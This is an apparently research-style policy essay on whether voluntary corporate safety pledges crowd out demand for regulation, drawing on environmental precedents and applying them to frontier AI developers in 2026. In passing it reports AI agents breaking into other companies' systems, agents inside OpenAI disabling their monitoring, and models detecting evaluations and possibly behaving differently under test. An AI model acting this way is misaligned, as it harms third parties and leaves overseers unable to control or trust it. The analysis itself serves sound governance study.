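In this invented example, support for a law rises 0.6 points for each one-point increase in the belief that a law is feasible, and falls 0.3 points for each one-point increase in the belief that the problem is being fixed.

| | One company acts | Whole industry acts |
|---|---|---|
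| "A law is feasible" rises by | 10 | 10 |
| Effect on support | +6 | +6 |
| "Already being fixed" rises by | 10 | 30 |
| Effect on support | −3 | −9 |
| Total change in support | +3 | −3 |

Public support for a law can therefore rise after one company acts and fall after they all do. This would explain much of the difference between Walmart's small positive effect and the crowding out that Malhotra and colleagues found. But the explanation rests partly on correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the information and not the beliefs. People who think a law is feasible may support it for other reasons.

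Climate policy provides a similar example. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* (2021) reports an experiment in which reading about companies' climate efforts increased support for cutting emissions. But reading about these efforts also made conservatives and moderates less worried about climate change, which reduced their support for government policies, and the two effects cancelled out.

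Participation can't be the whole explanation, since Kim and colleagues found little crowding out even when the whole industry acted. The public may also have changed. Companies talk about their good works so much that people in a comparison group may assume voluntary efforts are already under way, and so would learn little from reading about another one. The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked.

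A small average effect could hide large, opposing effects among political groups. If a pledge lowers support by 6 points among half the public and raises it by 6 among the other half, the average doesn't change. Dana and Nadler found that announced changes in corporate practice could increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics. But the political pattern isn't consistent across studies. Kolcava found signs of crowding out on the left, the climate experiment found them among conservatives and moderates, and Amengual and Bartley found them across the political spectrum.

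Crowding out can also be reasonable. If companies have voluntarily removed half of a danger, a law has less left to do, and the remaining half may be more expensive to remove. Crowding out is a problem when people believe companies have done much more than they have, and the Swiss results suggest that correcting this belief won't restore much demand for a law.

Effects this small may matter little compared with what the voluntary action achieves. In the first section's example, each point of pressure on a scale from 0 to 10 improved conduct by 4 points. Suppose a pledge directly improves conduct by 5 points but reduces demand for a law by 3 points out of 100, and that pressure falls in proportion, by 0.3. The lower pressure worsens conduct by 1.2 points, so the net improvement is 3.8. If demand fell by 30 points, the loss would be 12 points, and the pledge would do more harm than good. Most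 of the measured effects are much closer to 3 than to 30.

### What people want for AI

We have not yet found a study that tests crowding out for AI by telling people about a developer's safety pledge and measuring whether this reduces their support for a law. Existing surveys and experiments cover related questions.

The largest study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, covers 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, participants repeatedly chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they were national or international.

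People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. They were only 3 points more likely to choose a government's proposal (about 51.5% of the time) than a technology firm's (about 48.5%).

The preference for government came from China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Most people therefore seem to care more about whether the rules are for safety than about who writes them, so a convincing safety pledge could be fairly effective at reducing demand for a law. But a rule that a company writes isn't necessarily voluntary, since SB 53 makes companies' own safety plans binding.

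Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who trusted technology firms were neither more nor less supportive of regulating AI. This is a reason to doubt that a pledge would reduce demand for a law just by making a company look more trustworthy. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of regulation, so a pledge that made AI seem safer might reduce that demand.

An experiment in Belgium comes closer to testing the effect of reassurance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that Kleizen and colleagues gave people general information about ethical AI in government, and that it had little effect on their trust or their support for policy. People's existing views about privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better than the information did. However, the experiment was about governments using AI, not companies building it.

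American polls show strong support for binding rules. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, according to elbalad.news' Arabic-language report *استطلاع*. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covers another 2026 survey, which found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test.

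The Quinnipiac poll probably doesn't measure how the White House Accord affected public opinion. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) came out two days after the signing, but The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac published a survey on AI on the day of the signing, so people probably answered before they had heard of the Accord. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers another poll, which came out on 8 October and found little confidence in either party to manage AI. That poll can't show what the Accord changed unless the pollster asked the same questions before the signing.

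The Georgia poll mentioned in the first section is a little more useful because the newspaper published it after the Accord. The Accord didn't eliminate demand for a law there, though that demand may have been higher before.

Even a good pair of polls could miss an effect of the size that Kim and colleagues found. If a pollster asked 1,000 people before a pledge and another 1,000 afterwards, and about 70% wanted a law, the margin of error on the change would be about 4 percentage points. An experiment would be more reliable. Three points in the Walmart study equalled about a seventh of a standard deviation, which puts the standard deviation at about 21. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, each group would need about

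2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (21 ÷ 3)² ≈ 770 people

A researcher could tell one group of survey respondents nothing, a second that one developer had joined the Accord, and a third that all the leading developers had. These three groups would require about 2,300 people in total, an ordinary size for an online survey. The researcher could also tell a fourth group that the companies choose their own auditors.

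Voluntary promises might reassure people even if they distrust AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but Amengual and Bartley's results suggest that people can accept a specific promise from a company they distrust. The Accord's promise to hire an external auditor is fairly specific. Trump and the executives signed the Accord as calls for tighter controls grew, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

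Officials don't seem to have lost interest after the signing, since the White House later set a deadline for hiring auditors. The companies' earlier promise may have made that requirement easier to impose. This looks more like Kim and colleagues' feasibility effect than crowding out, but the White House may have planned the requirement all along.

### Laws that reassure more than they protect

A law can also calm people without making them much safer. Kolcava and colleagues refer to the "thermostat model" of public opinion, in which people adjust what they ask for in response to what the government has done. A simple version is

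demand for more regulation = amount people want − amount they think exists

Suppose people want regulation at 80 on a scale of 100 and think it stands at 30. A new law adds 5 points of real protection, but news reports make it sound like 30. People now think regulation stands at 60, so their demand for more falls from 50 to 20, and campaigners lose most of their support. If people knew what the law really did, demand would fall only to 45.

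There is little evidence that this happens with AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that, in a survey in Portugal, transparency and strong regulation were the most important factors in building trust in the government's use of AI and reducing perceived risk. That is good news if the rules work, but people might feel just as reassured by rules that only sounded strong. No experiment found so far compares a strong AI law with a weak one that sounds similar.

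Some evidence also goes against the idea that laws make people complacent. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) finds that people who trust the government more tend to support both softer and stronger AI regulation. If passing a law increases trust in the government, it could make people want more laws. In the Quinnipiac poll, most Americans still wanted required standards even though three states had already passed disclosure laws. However, many respondents had probably never heard of the state laws, so the laws could hardly have reassured them.

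People seem to value ways of checking whether a scheme works. Kolcava and colleagues asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to choose between schemes that combined voluntary action with government oversight, covering either pesticides or the climate effects of finance. Support was higher for schemes that included monitoring, transparency, and new legislation if voluntary action failed. The Accord offers monitoring without much transparency, and it doesn't commit the government to pass a law if the companies fail.

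The same survey found that people held parliament somewhat less responsible for a policy's results when companies and other outside groups had helped to design it. That could be a problem for disclosure laws that let developers write their own safety plans. If a plan failed, voters might blame the developer and overlook the lawmakers who never required the plan to be adequate.

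## Whether findings from other industries apply to AI

The factories, wells and mines in the earlier studies did harm that people could count, so campaigners could cite it as evidence and researchers could measure what the pressure achieved. Harm from frontier AI is harder to count, so some of the findings apply to it better than others.

### What the earlier findings relied on

| Condition | In the earlier studies | In frontier AI |
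|---|---|---|
| A measured harm | Pounds of chemicals, salt in rivers, injuries in mines | Possible for incidents, very hard for catastrophic risks |
| Visible differences between firms | Anyone could rank factories by their emissions | Weak, because developers choose their own tests and thresholds |
| An outside group with leverage | Local campaigners, newspapers, investors and lenders | Strong when there is a victim, weaker otherwise |
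| A regulator able to check | Inspectors with instruments and legal limits | Few staff, limited access, few agreed limits |
| Time to correct mistakes | Years of annual reports | Enough for small incidents, perhaps none for a catastrophe |

People are more likely to organize against a company if they know it has harmed them. Someone who lives near a fracking well can join a local group, and water quality improved more where such groups existed. Catastrophic AI risk is spread across everyone, so no particular group has a reason to campaign against it. That changes when an incident has an identifiable victim. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks Hugging Face's chief executive was discussing the attack on national television, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A hacked technology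 company also has engineers, lawyers and evidence, which most people living beside a factory lack.

AI regulators are in a weaker position than the officials in the Chinese experiment, who could respond to a complaint by visiting the plant and comparing its emissions with a legal limit. An American official who receives a complaint about a model usually has no legal limit to apply, and may not be able to examine the model at all. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies currently decide whether to give outsiders access, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The European AI Office can demand access, but its powers are new.

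The 33/50 programme gave companies several years to cut emissions, and factories reported every year, so officials could respond to disappointing results. The same approach can work for minor AI incidents, since the developer can fix the fault and report again. It's a poor way to manage the catastrophes SB 53 covers, because the first clear proof that a safeguard was too weak might be the deaths of more than 50 people.

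### Pounds of a chemical and judgements about risk

A chemist could check a factory's report that it released 20,000 pounds of solvent. The factory may measure badly or lie, but a single year's reports are enough to distinguish it from one that releases 200,000 pounds. An AI developer's most important disclosure is a judgement about something rare and severe, for example that its new model wouldn't give much help to someone making a biological weapon. If a rival calls its model "medium risk", readers can't tell whether that model is more dangerous, the rival tested more thoroughly, or its staff choose their words more cautiously.

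Testing harder can make a company look worse. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, each of which completes a forbidden task in 1% of attempts. The chance that n attempts will reveal the problem is

1 − 0.99^n

If a problem appears in 1% of attempts, a developer that makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of finding it, while one that makes 10 has a 10% chance. The less careful developer will probably publish the more reassuring report, without lying. SB 53's ban on false statements might not help, because it exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, and experts haven't agreed how many attempts a reasonable developer would make. Private fracking companies had to claim trade secrets to hide their worst chemicals, but an AI developer can get a similar result by choosing easier tests.

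A clean safety record doesn't help readers much either. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a reckless one has a 5% chance. The careful developer has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, compared with 77% for the reckless developer. Someone who had no idea which was which, and then saw one of them go five years without a catastrophe, could be only 55% confident that it was the careful one.

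Even an honest developer may misjudge its model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a test could understate what they would do in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that cut emissions during official tests, which researchers exposed by measuring the cars on ordinary roads. The AI equivalent would be to monitor models while people use them, although nobody may have intended a model to behave differently during tests.

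Given these problems, Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of how one model performed on one day. This is sensible, since developers change their models often. But outside certification apparently didn't make the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme effective, and a developer with excellent testing procedures could still release a dangerous model. Even so, there may be no better option than certifying processes and monitoring until the tests improve.

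Some AI disclosures are more concrete, like pounds of solvent. A developer can report how many times its agents entered someone else's computers, how long an outside evaluator had access, or whether it met a deadline. According to CBS News, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has put the number of known incidents at OpenAI at 80. Even such a count depends on how closely a company watches its agents, so a low number could mean that the agents behaved well or that the company missed incidents. Victims who notice an intrusion can correct some of the undercounting.

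A disclosure law could also make developers' judgements easier to compare by requiring each company to report how many attempts it made, who made them, and what result it would have treated as a failure. Readers still wouldn't know the true risk, but they could see, for example, that one developer had made 10 attempts and another 300.

### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Lawmakers who don't want to wait for an AI disaster can study what happened with other technologies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* examines three cases at length.

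Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while publicly emphasizing doubt. In 1954, an American Cancer Society study found that smokers' death rate was 52% higher than nonsmokers'. Companies didn't have to print a warning on cigarette packs until 1966, and they successfully lobbied to keep it to a single line. A weaker federal rule then overrode stronger state measures. In 1998, the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, agreeing to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

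That is an enormous penalty, but it came 34 years after the Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar paid after 34 years costs a company only 19 cents today. A tobacco executive in 1964 might therefore have thought it worthwhile to keep denying the link even if he had known that the settlement was coming.

ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain or speculative. The California report argues that independent assessments could have given policymakers better evidence much earlier.

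The third case is about the design of the early internet, which engineers built for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of those machines within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses in the network remained and became harder to fix as more people and companies came to depend on it.

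The report also describes safety rules that worked. American regulators use both penalties and rewards, fining farmers who misuse pesticides and helping them adopt safer methods. Building codes specify details as small as the height of a stair, but they haven't stopped people from building houses. Seat belts have saved an estimated 8,900 American lives a year over the past four decades. Yet 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them in 1984, long after cars had to include them, so public demand is evidently an imperfect guide to which rules are worth having.

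These cases have a selection problem. The working group chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and in the three long cases the people who worried were right. A fairer sample would include technologies whose critics were wrong, along with the harm done by unnecessary rules. Such a sample would be hard to assemble because historians write less about disasters that never happened.

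The tobacco and oil cases also concern companies that hid what they knew. A law that forces companies to publish internal studies can't reveal a danger that nobody has discovered. The California report says that developers alone can't fully understand the risks of their models. Leading AI companies have also publicized many of those risks, and the report says it isn't attributing the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI developers.

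The successful examples are weaker guides for different reasons. Engineers can crash-test cars until they know which seat belt works, and a driver who buckles up gets most of the benefit personally. The report acknowledges that individuals can't opt out of an AI catastrophe in this way. It also notes that rules for buildings and pesticides are easier to apply because both stay in one place.

The internet case seems the most useful because it doesn't depend on anyone having lied, and it shows why early rules can matter even when the evidence is incomplete. If AI follows the same pattern, courts will step in when legislatures don't act, which is roughly what happened in 2026. The tobacco case's lesson for Congress is to be careful about overriding stricter state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, would override only less strict state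 laws.

### A self-regulatory body like the one for stockbrokers

American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members, inspects them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and can change its rules. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a similar body for frontier developers. Congress would require them to join, the industry would pay for it, and a federal agency would have the final say. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it without running them, the body could suspend the model and impose a fine.

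The idea quickly gained powerful supporters. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by July, Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division, had endorsed versions of it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another.

The best argument for this model is that it has explicit penalties and compulsory membership, which Responsible Care lacked. A developer wouldn't lose customers by running extra tests if its rivals had to run the same ones, and a statute could protect the companies from antitrust claims. The body could also act quickly. FINRA's minor rule changes, for example, take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Regulating companies instead of individual products is common in finance and insurance (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and it would reduce the need to keep revising a compute threshold.

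Critics worry about industry funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that provide computing power. Nguyen and colleagues want more separation, with no industry money for the people who define what "safe" means.

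A Cato Institute analysis argues that self-regulation tends to turn into federal regulation. In 1934 Congress let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves and gave the SEC reserve powers. After problems accumulated, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. Constitutional limits add to this tendency, because Congress can't give a private body the power to put a company out of business without government review. A federal appeals court has concluded that FINRA probably can't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviews the case. Such reviews would make a private AI regulator fairer but slower, and speed is one of the main reasons to choose a private body. The analysis favors several specialized bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biology, each under an agency that already knows the subject.

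The difference in evidence seems a bigger obstacle than funding or the Constitution. A stockbroker's records contain prices, dates and amounts of money. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, which Thomas cites as a failure that led to reform, a strange pattern in Nasdaq share prices made researchers suspicious. Bernie Madoff fooled regulators for years, but money that should have been in his clients' accounts was missing. An AI body would often have to decide whether a developer's opinion about an unlikely disaster was reasonable, with no comparable evidence to check it against.

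Thomas replies that FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while the AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, so it would be harder for them to hide. This answers the concern about fraud well, but closer attention doesn't produce an agreed measure of danger. He also accepts that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same advantages, including freedom to pay engineers around $1 million a year, but he doubts that it would.

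The proposal's effect on public pressure would depend largely on whether the body published its findings about each developer. Confidential findings might reassure people without letting them judge for themselves.

### The test of July to November 2026

Developers came under unusually strong pressure in the second half of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, other incidents became public, including the breach of an Australian government website. Employees of AI companies published an open letter. Some companies paused part of their training and promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Democrats then won control of both houses of the US Congress.

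| Response | Likeliest explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announced the July attack | Reputation | Its own concern |
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | Their own concern | Fear of lawsuits or government action |
| Both pledged to host evaluators | Their own concern and fear of law | Reputation, and pressure to match a rival |
| OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors | Its earlier promises | Fear of law after the election |

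OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 didn't require a public announcement, since incident reports under that law are confidential. But Hugging Face could have disclosed the attack itself, so silence would have risked a worse scandal. That suggests developers will be less open about incidents that have no outside victim. There is at least one exception, since OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. But OpenAI was already under close scrutiny by then, so it's hard to know whether it would have reported this otherwise.

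The training pauses are better evidence of real concern, because pausing costs money and gives rivals time to catch up. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one type of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after another incident. No known law required these pauses. Still, the developers may have had purely commercial reasons for them, as a carmaker may when it stops its production line over a serious fault, because a developer whose agents attack strangers has to worry about being sued.

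The evaluator pledges are the hardest response to explain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in a September essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company made its pledge because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic compared them to the inspectors that bank regulators keep inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. However, Anthropic chose METR itself, whereas banks can't choose their inspectors.

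The terms of METR's access to Anthropic matter more than the announcement of it. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can remove narrowly defined information, and METR can publicly object. A company that cared only about publicity probably wouldn't take that risk. However, Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and another evaluator, SecureBio, still needs Anthropic's approval. Concern for reputation seems to have made the companies want both credit for openness and control over bad news.

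Outside pressure may have improved the terms. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to receive no payment that depends on their findings. But METR was also negotiating for itself, so the letter may have made little difference.

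OpenAI's version is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with restricted access but the right to explain those restrictions publicly. Another assessor has only six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and says nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says instead that political pressure forced OpenAI to make them, citing the fact that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, which is itself voluntary.

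The filing of California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack did not prompt OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced the assessors, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* had come out three days earlier. OpenAI may still have expected the suit, since it says it had been in contact with the attorney general's office.

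The suit resembles the Chinese experiment, where publicity led officials to enforce the law. Bonta relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, both much older than SB 53. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000. Bonta also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to, which could cost it far more.

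The election came after the September pledges, so it can't have caused them, though companies could read the polls and may have expected the result. Companies now have more reason to fear a federal law, but the president could still veto one. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, short of the 290 and 67 votes they would need to override a veto on their own. The states may be a more immediate threat, because Democrats also won six more governorships and took over the attorney general's office in five states.

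Separating these causes properly requires a comparison group of similar developers that didn't face the same pressure. Suppose OpenAI's disclosure score rose from 40 to 60 after the attack, while its rivals' average rose from 40 to 55. Subtracting the rivals' increase from OpenAI's gives an effect of 5 points. But if the rivals improved only because the attack frightened them too, the attack's real effect on OpenAI was 20 points. The effect of the employees' letter is also hard to isolate, because the letter appeared amid the incidents and threats of regulation, and managers at every leading developer could read it.

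### Which findings carry over

The findings about companies' incentives apply to AI fairly well, because they don't depend on measuring the harm. A developer that hopes to avoid an expensive law has the same reason as a chemical company to offer modest improvements. Pledge schemes without penalties are likely to shelter some members that do very little. Developers will probably also claim more exemptions for trade secrets and security when they fear further regulation, as private fracking companies did.

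The evidence that disclosure reduces harm applies only partly to AI. It should apply to facts that outsiders can check, such as a break-in or a missed deadline for hiring an auditor. Publicity about these facts can also prompt officials to investigate if they have a law to enforce. The evidence is much weaker for developers' assessments of catastrophic risk, because pressure could easily make reports more reassuring without making models safer. The experiments on crowding out also apply partly. They tested how people react to companies' promises, and people may react similarly to promises from AI developers, but those are harder to check than whether shops still use plastic packaging.

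The sizes of the effects don't carry over to AI. A 17.8% fall in chloride near fracking wells can't be used to estimate how much a disclosure law would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. The finding that large polluters improved most after joining 33/50 doesn't carry over either, because campaigners could see their emissions, while the most dangerous AI model may be one that its developer hasn't released.

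## How the small number of developers matters

The Environmental Protection Agency invited more than 10,000 companies to join its 33/50 programme, but a scheme for frontier AI would need only a handful. Brookings estimates that California's SB 53 covers five to eight companies, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten frontier developers in the United States. A government can supervise so few companies cheaply, and a refusal to cooperate is easy to notice. But a few rich companies can also organize against a law more easily than thousands of small ones.

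### How compute is divided

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column gives each developer's share of their combined total.

| Developer | Estimated compute | 90% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
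| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

Together they used about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at roughly 12 to 16 million, depending on how long buyers take to install their chips. The five therefore had between 38% and 51% of it, and Epoch AI thinks they probably had less than half.

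Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, and Anthropic has agreed to rent a whole data centre from SpaceXAI, a direct rival.

A developer with a small share of compute can still do harm. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier example, SpaceXAI's chips together could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under five days.

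Other developers aren't very far behind. Epoch AI describes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as "not too far behind in quality", and gives the Chinese company DeepSeek's as an example. The compute estimates from earlier give a rough idea of how long a follower needs to catch up. If it has a tenth of a leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it can match the leader's current model after

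log(10) ÷ log(6) ≈ 1.3 years

At the slower rate of threefold a year, this would take 2.1 years, and at sixtyfold, about seven months. The calculation assumes that the follower learns the leader's methods but gets no more chips. Only a few companies can build the newest models, but many more may be able to build an equally dangerous one a year or two later. Europe's lower threshold is already starting to cover more models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross it within months.

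### Free-riding among a few firms

If some companies' voluntary efforts prevent a law, the others escape it without doing anything. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study whether a voluntary scheme can survive this free-riding. In their model, a government sets an emissions target for a whole industry and threatens to tax every firm if the industry misses it.

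Their simplest example has two identical firms, each of which emits 10 units and earns $100 without regulation. Cutting emissions costs a firm the square of the cut, so cutting 2 units costs $4. The government wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. A tax of $4 per unit would achieve this and leave each firm with 100 − 4 − (4 × 8) = $64. The table shows what the firms earn if they can avoid the tax by meeting the target voluntarily, with Firm 1's profit first.

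| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 joins** | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If Firm 2 joins, Firm 1 does better by staying out. But if Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 should join and make the whole cut itself, which leaves it with $84 instead of $64. One firm therefore makes all the cuts. The industry still meets its target, but the cuts cost $16 instead of the $8 they would cost if the firms shared them.

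With more firms, Dawson and Segerson find that a successful scheme attracts only as many members as it needs to be worthwhile for those members. Everyone joins only if a single refusal would bring on the tax. In an extension of their example, the smallest share of firms that can sustain the scheme is

√(c ÷ (2 − c))

where c is the fraction by which the government wants to cut emissions. For a 20% cut, a third of the firms is enough and the rest can free-ride. The next table shows how demanding the target must be before every firm has to join.

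| Number of firms | Cut above which every firm must join |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 50 | 98% |

A small industry can therefore sustain full participation over a much wider range of targets, but if the target is modest, some firms can free-ride even when there are only five. The scheme can also fail completely, because if no firm can afford to meet the target alone, each may wait for the others, and then all of them pay the tax.

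Brau and Carraro (2010), in *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets*, suggest two ways to get more firms to join a voluntary agreement. A government can let the agreement take effect only after a minimum number of firms have signed, so that a firm can't assume the others will manage without it. It can also reserve some of the benefits for members. British companies that signed climate agreements, for example, got an 80% reduction in a tax on their energy use. With both measures, their model usually predicts that either all firms sign or none do.

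Brau and Carraro also warn against letting members close the scheme to newcomers, because members can gain by keeping some firms out. An AI scheme that gave its members easier access to government contracts should therefore have published conditions for joining, and existing members shouldn't decide who meets them.

### Five promises compared with fifty

Signing a pledge is easier than keeping it. If each of n firms independently has a 90% chance of keeping its pledge for a year, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^n.

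| Number of firms | Chance that all keep the pledge | Average number that break it | Reliability each firm needs for a 90% chance that all keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.5 | 97.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5 | 99.8% |

If each firm independently has a 90% chance of keeping the pledge in a given year, the chance that all five keep it that year is about 59%. That is far higher than it would be with fifty firms, but still low if one broken promise could lead to a catastrophe. The chance that all five keep the pledge every year for five years is 0.9^25, or about 7%.

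AI developers' decisions aren't independent. They face the same investors and much the same competition, so they may all keep their promises in a calm year and all break them when one company makes a breakthrough. In the extreme case, all five keep the pledge 90% of the time and none keeps it the other 10%. For someone who needs every firm to comply, that is better than the 59% expected if the firms decided independently, but it also means that whenever one firm breaks the pledge, the others do too.

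Someone also has to check that developers comply. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that researchers had largely ignored the cost of enforcing voluntary agreements. This cost is manageable when there are only a few companies. If each developer had six resident evaluators, like the METR team at Anthropic, five developers would need 30 people and fifty would need 300, which is probably more qualified people than are available.

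### A few signatures that look like an industry

All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates have signed the White House Accord, so a newspaper could reasonably report that America's leading AI companies had all joined. Such a report may reduce demand for a law, because Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that voluntary programmes have this effect most when a whole industry takes part.

But the five probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and none of them is Chinese. Full participation is also weak evidence of how much each company has promised. If a pledge were both modest and costly to keep, some companies would free-ride under Dawson and Segerson's model. When every company signs a modest pledge, keeping it may cost them very little, or some may not expect to keep it. They may also be signing for good publicity, which the model leaves out.

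There are so few frontier AI developers that a pledge signed by six of them can look like it covers the whole industry, while a chemical industry pledge with six signatures would look incomplete. The public therefore has more reason to ask what each AI company will do differently.

### Easier to watch and easier to influence

Having few developers also makes a law easier to enforce, because the government needs fewer inspectors and outsiders can keep track of who has complied. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* checked whether companies had published the training data summaries required by the EU's AI Act. It found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and couldn't tell whether OpenAI had a valid reason for the omission. New York's RAISE Act goes further in involving outsiders by letting members of the public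 report suspected safety incidents to the state, according to WRFA.

California's incident summaries are anonymous, but if one describes an unusual incident and only five to eight companies could have been responsible, readers may guess which company it was. A correct guess would help direct public pressure at the right company. However, officials might respond by making the summaries vaguer, and an innocent company would be hurt if readers guessed wrong.

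Concentration also increases the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. One cause is that the companies employ most of the experts. Toner and Fist warned about capture by powerful incumbents and about agencies' lack of expertise, but their workshops used staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors. Toner was also on the board of OpenAI's non-profit at the time. This doesn't mean the workshops' conclusions were wrong, but it shows how hard it is to discuss frontier AI without the companies' help.

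Having few developers also makes it easier for the industry to lobby against regulation. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $100 million a year, and a $10 million campaign could defeat it. With five equal firms, each would save $20 million a year, so any one of them could profitably fund the whole campaign. With 500 firms, each would save only $200,000, so they would have to persuade one another to contribute. Some might leave the expense to others, and this free-riding weakens a large industry's lobbying as it does its safety pledges.

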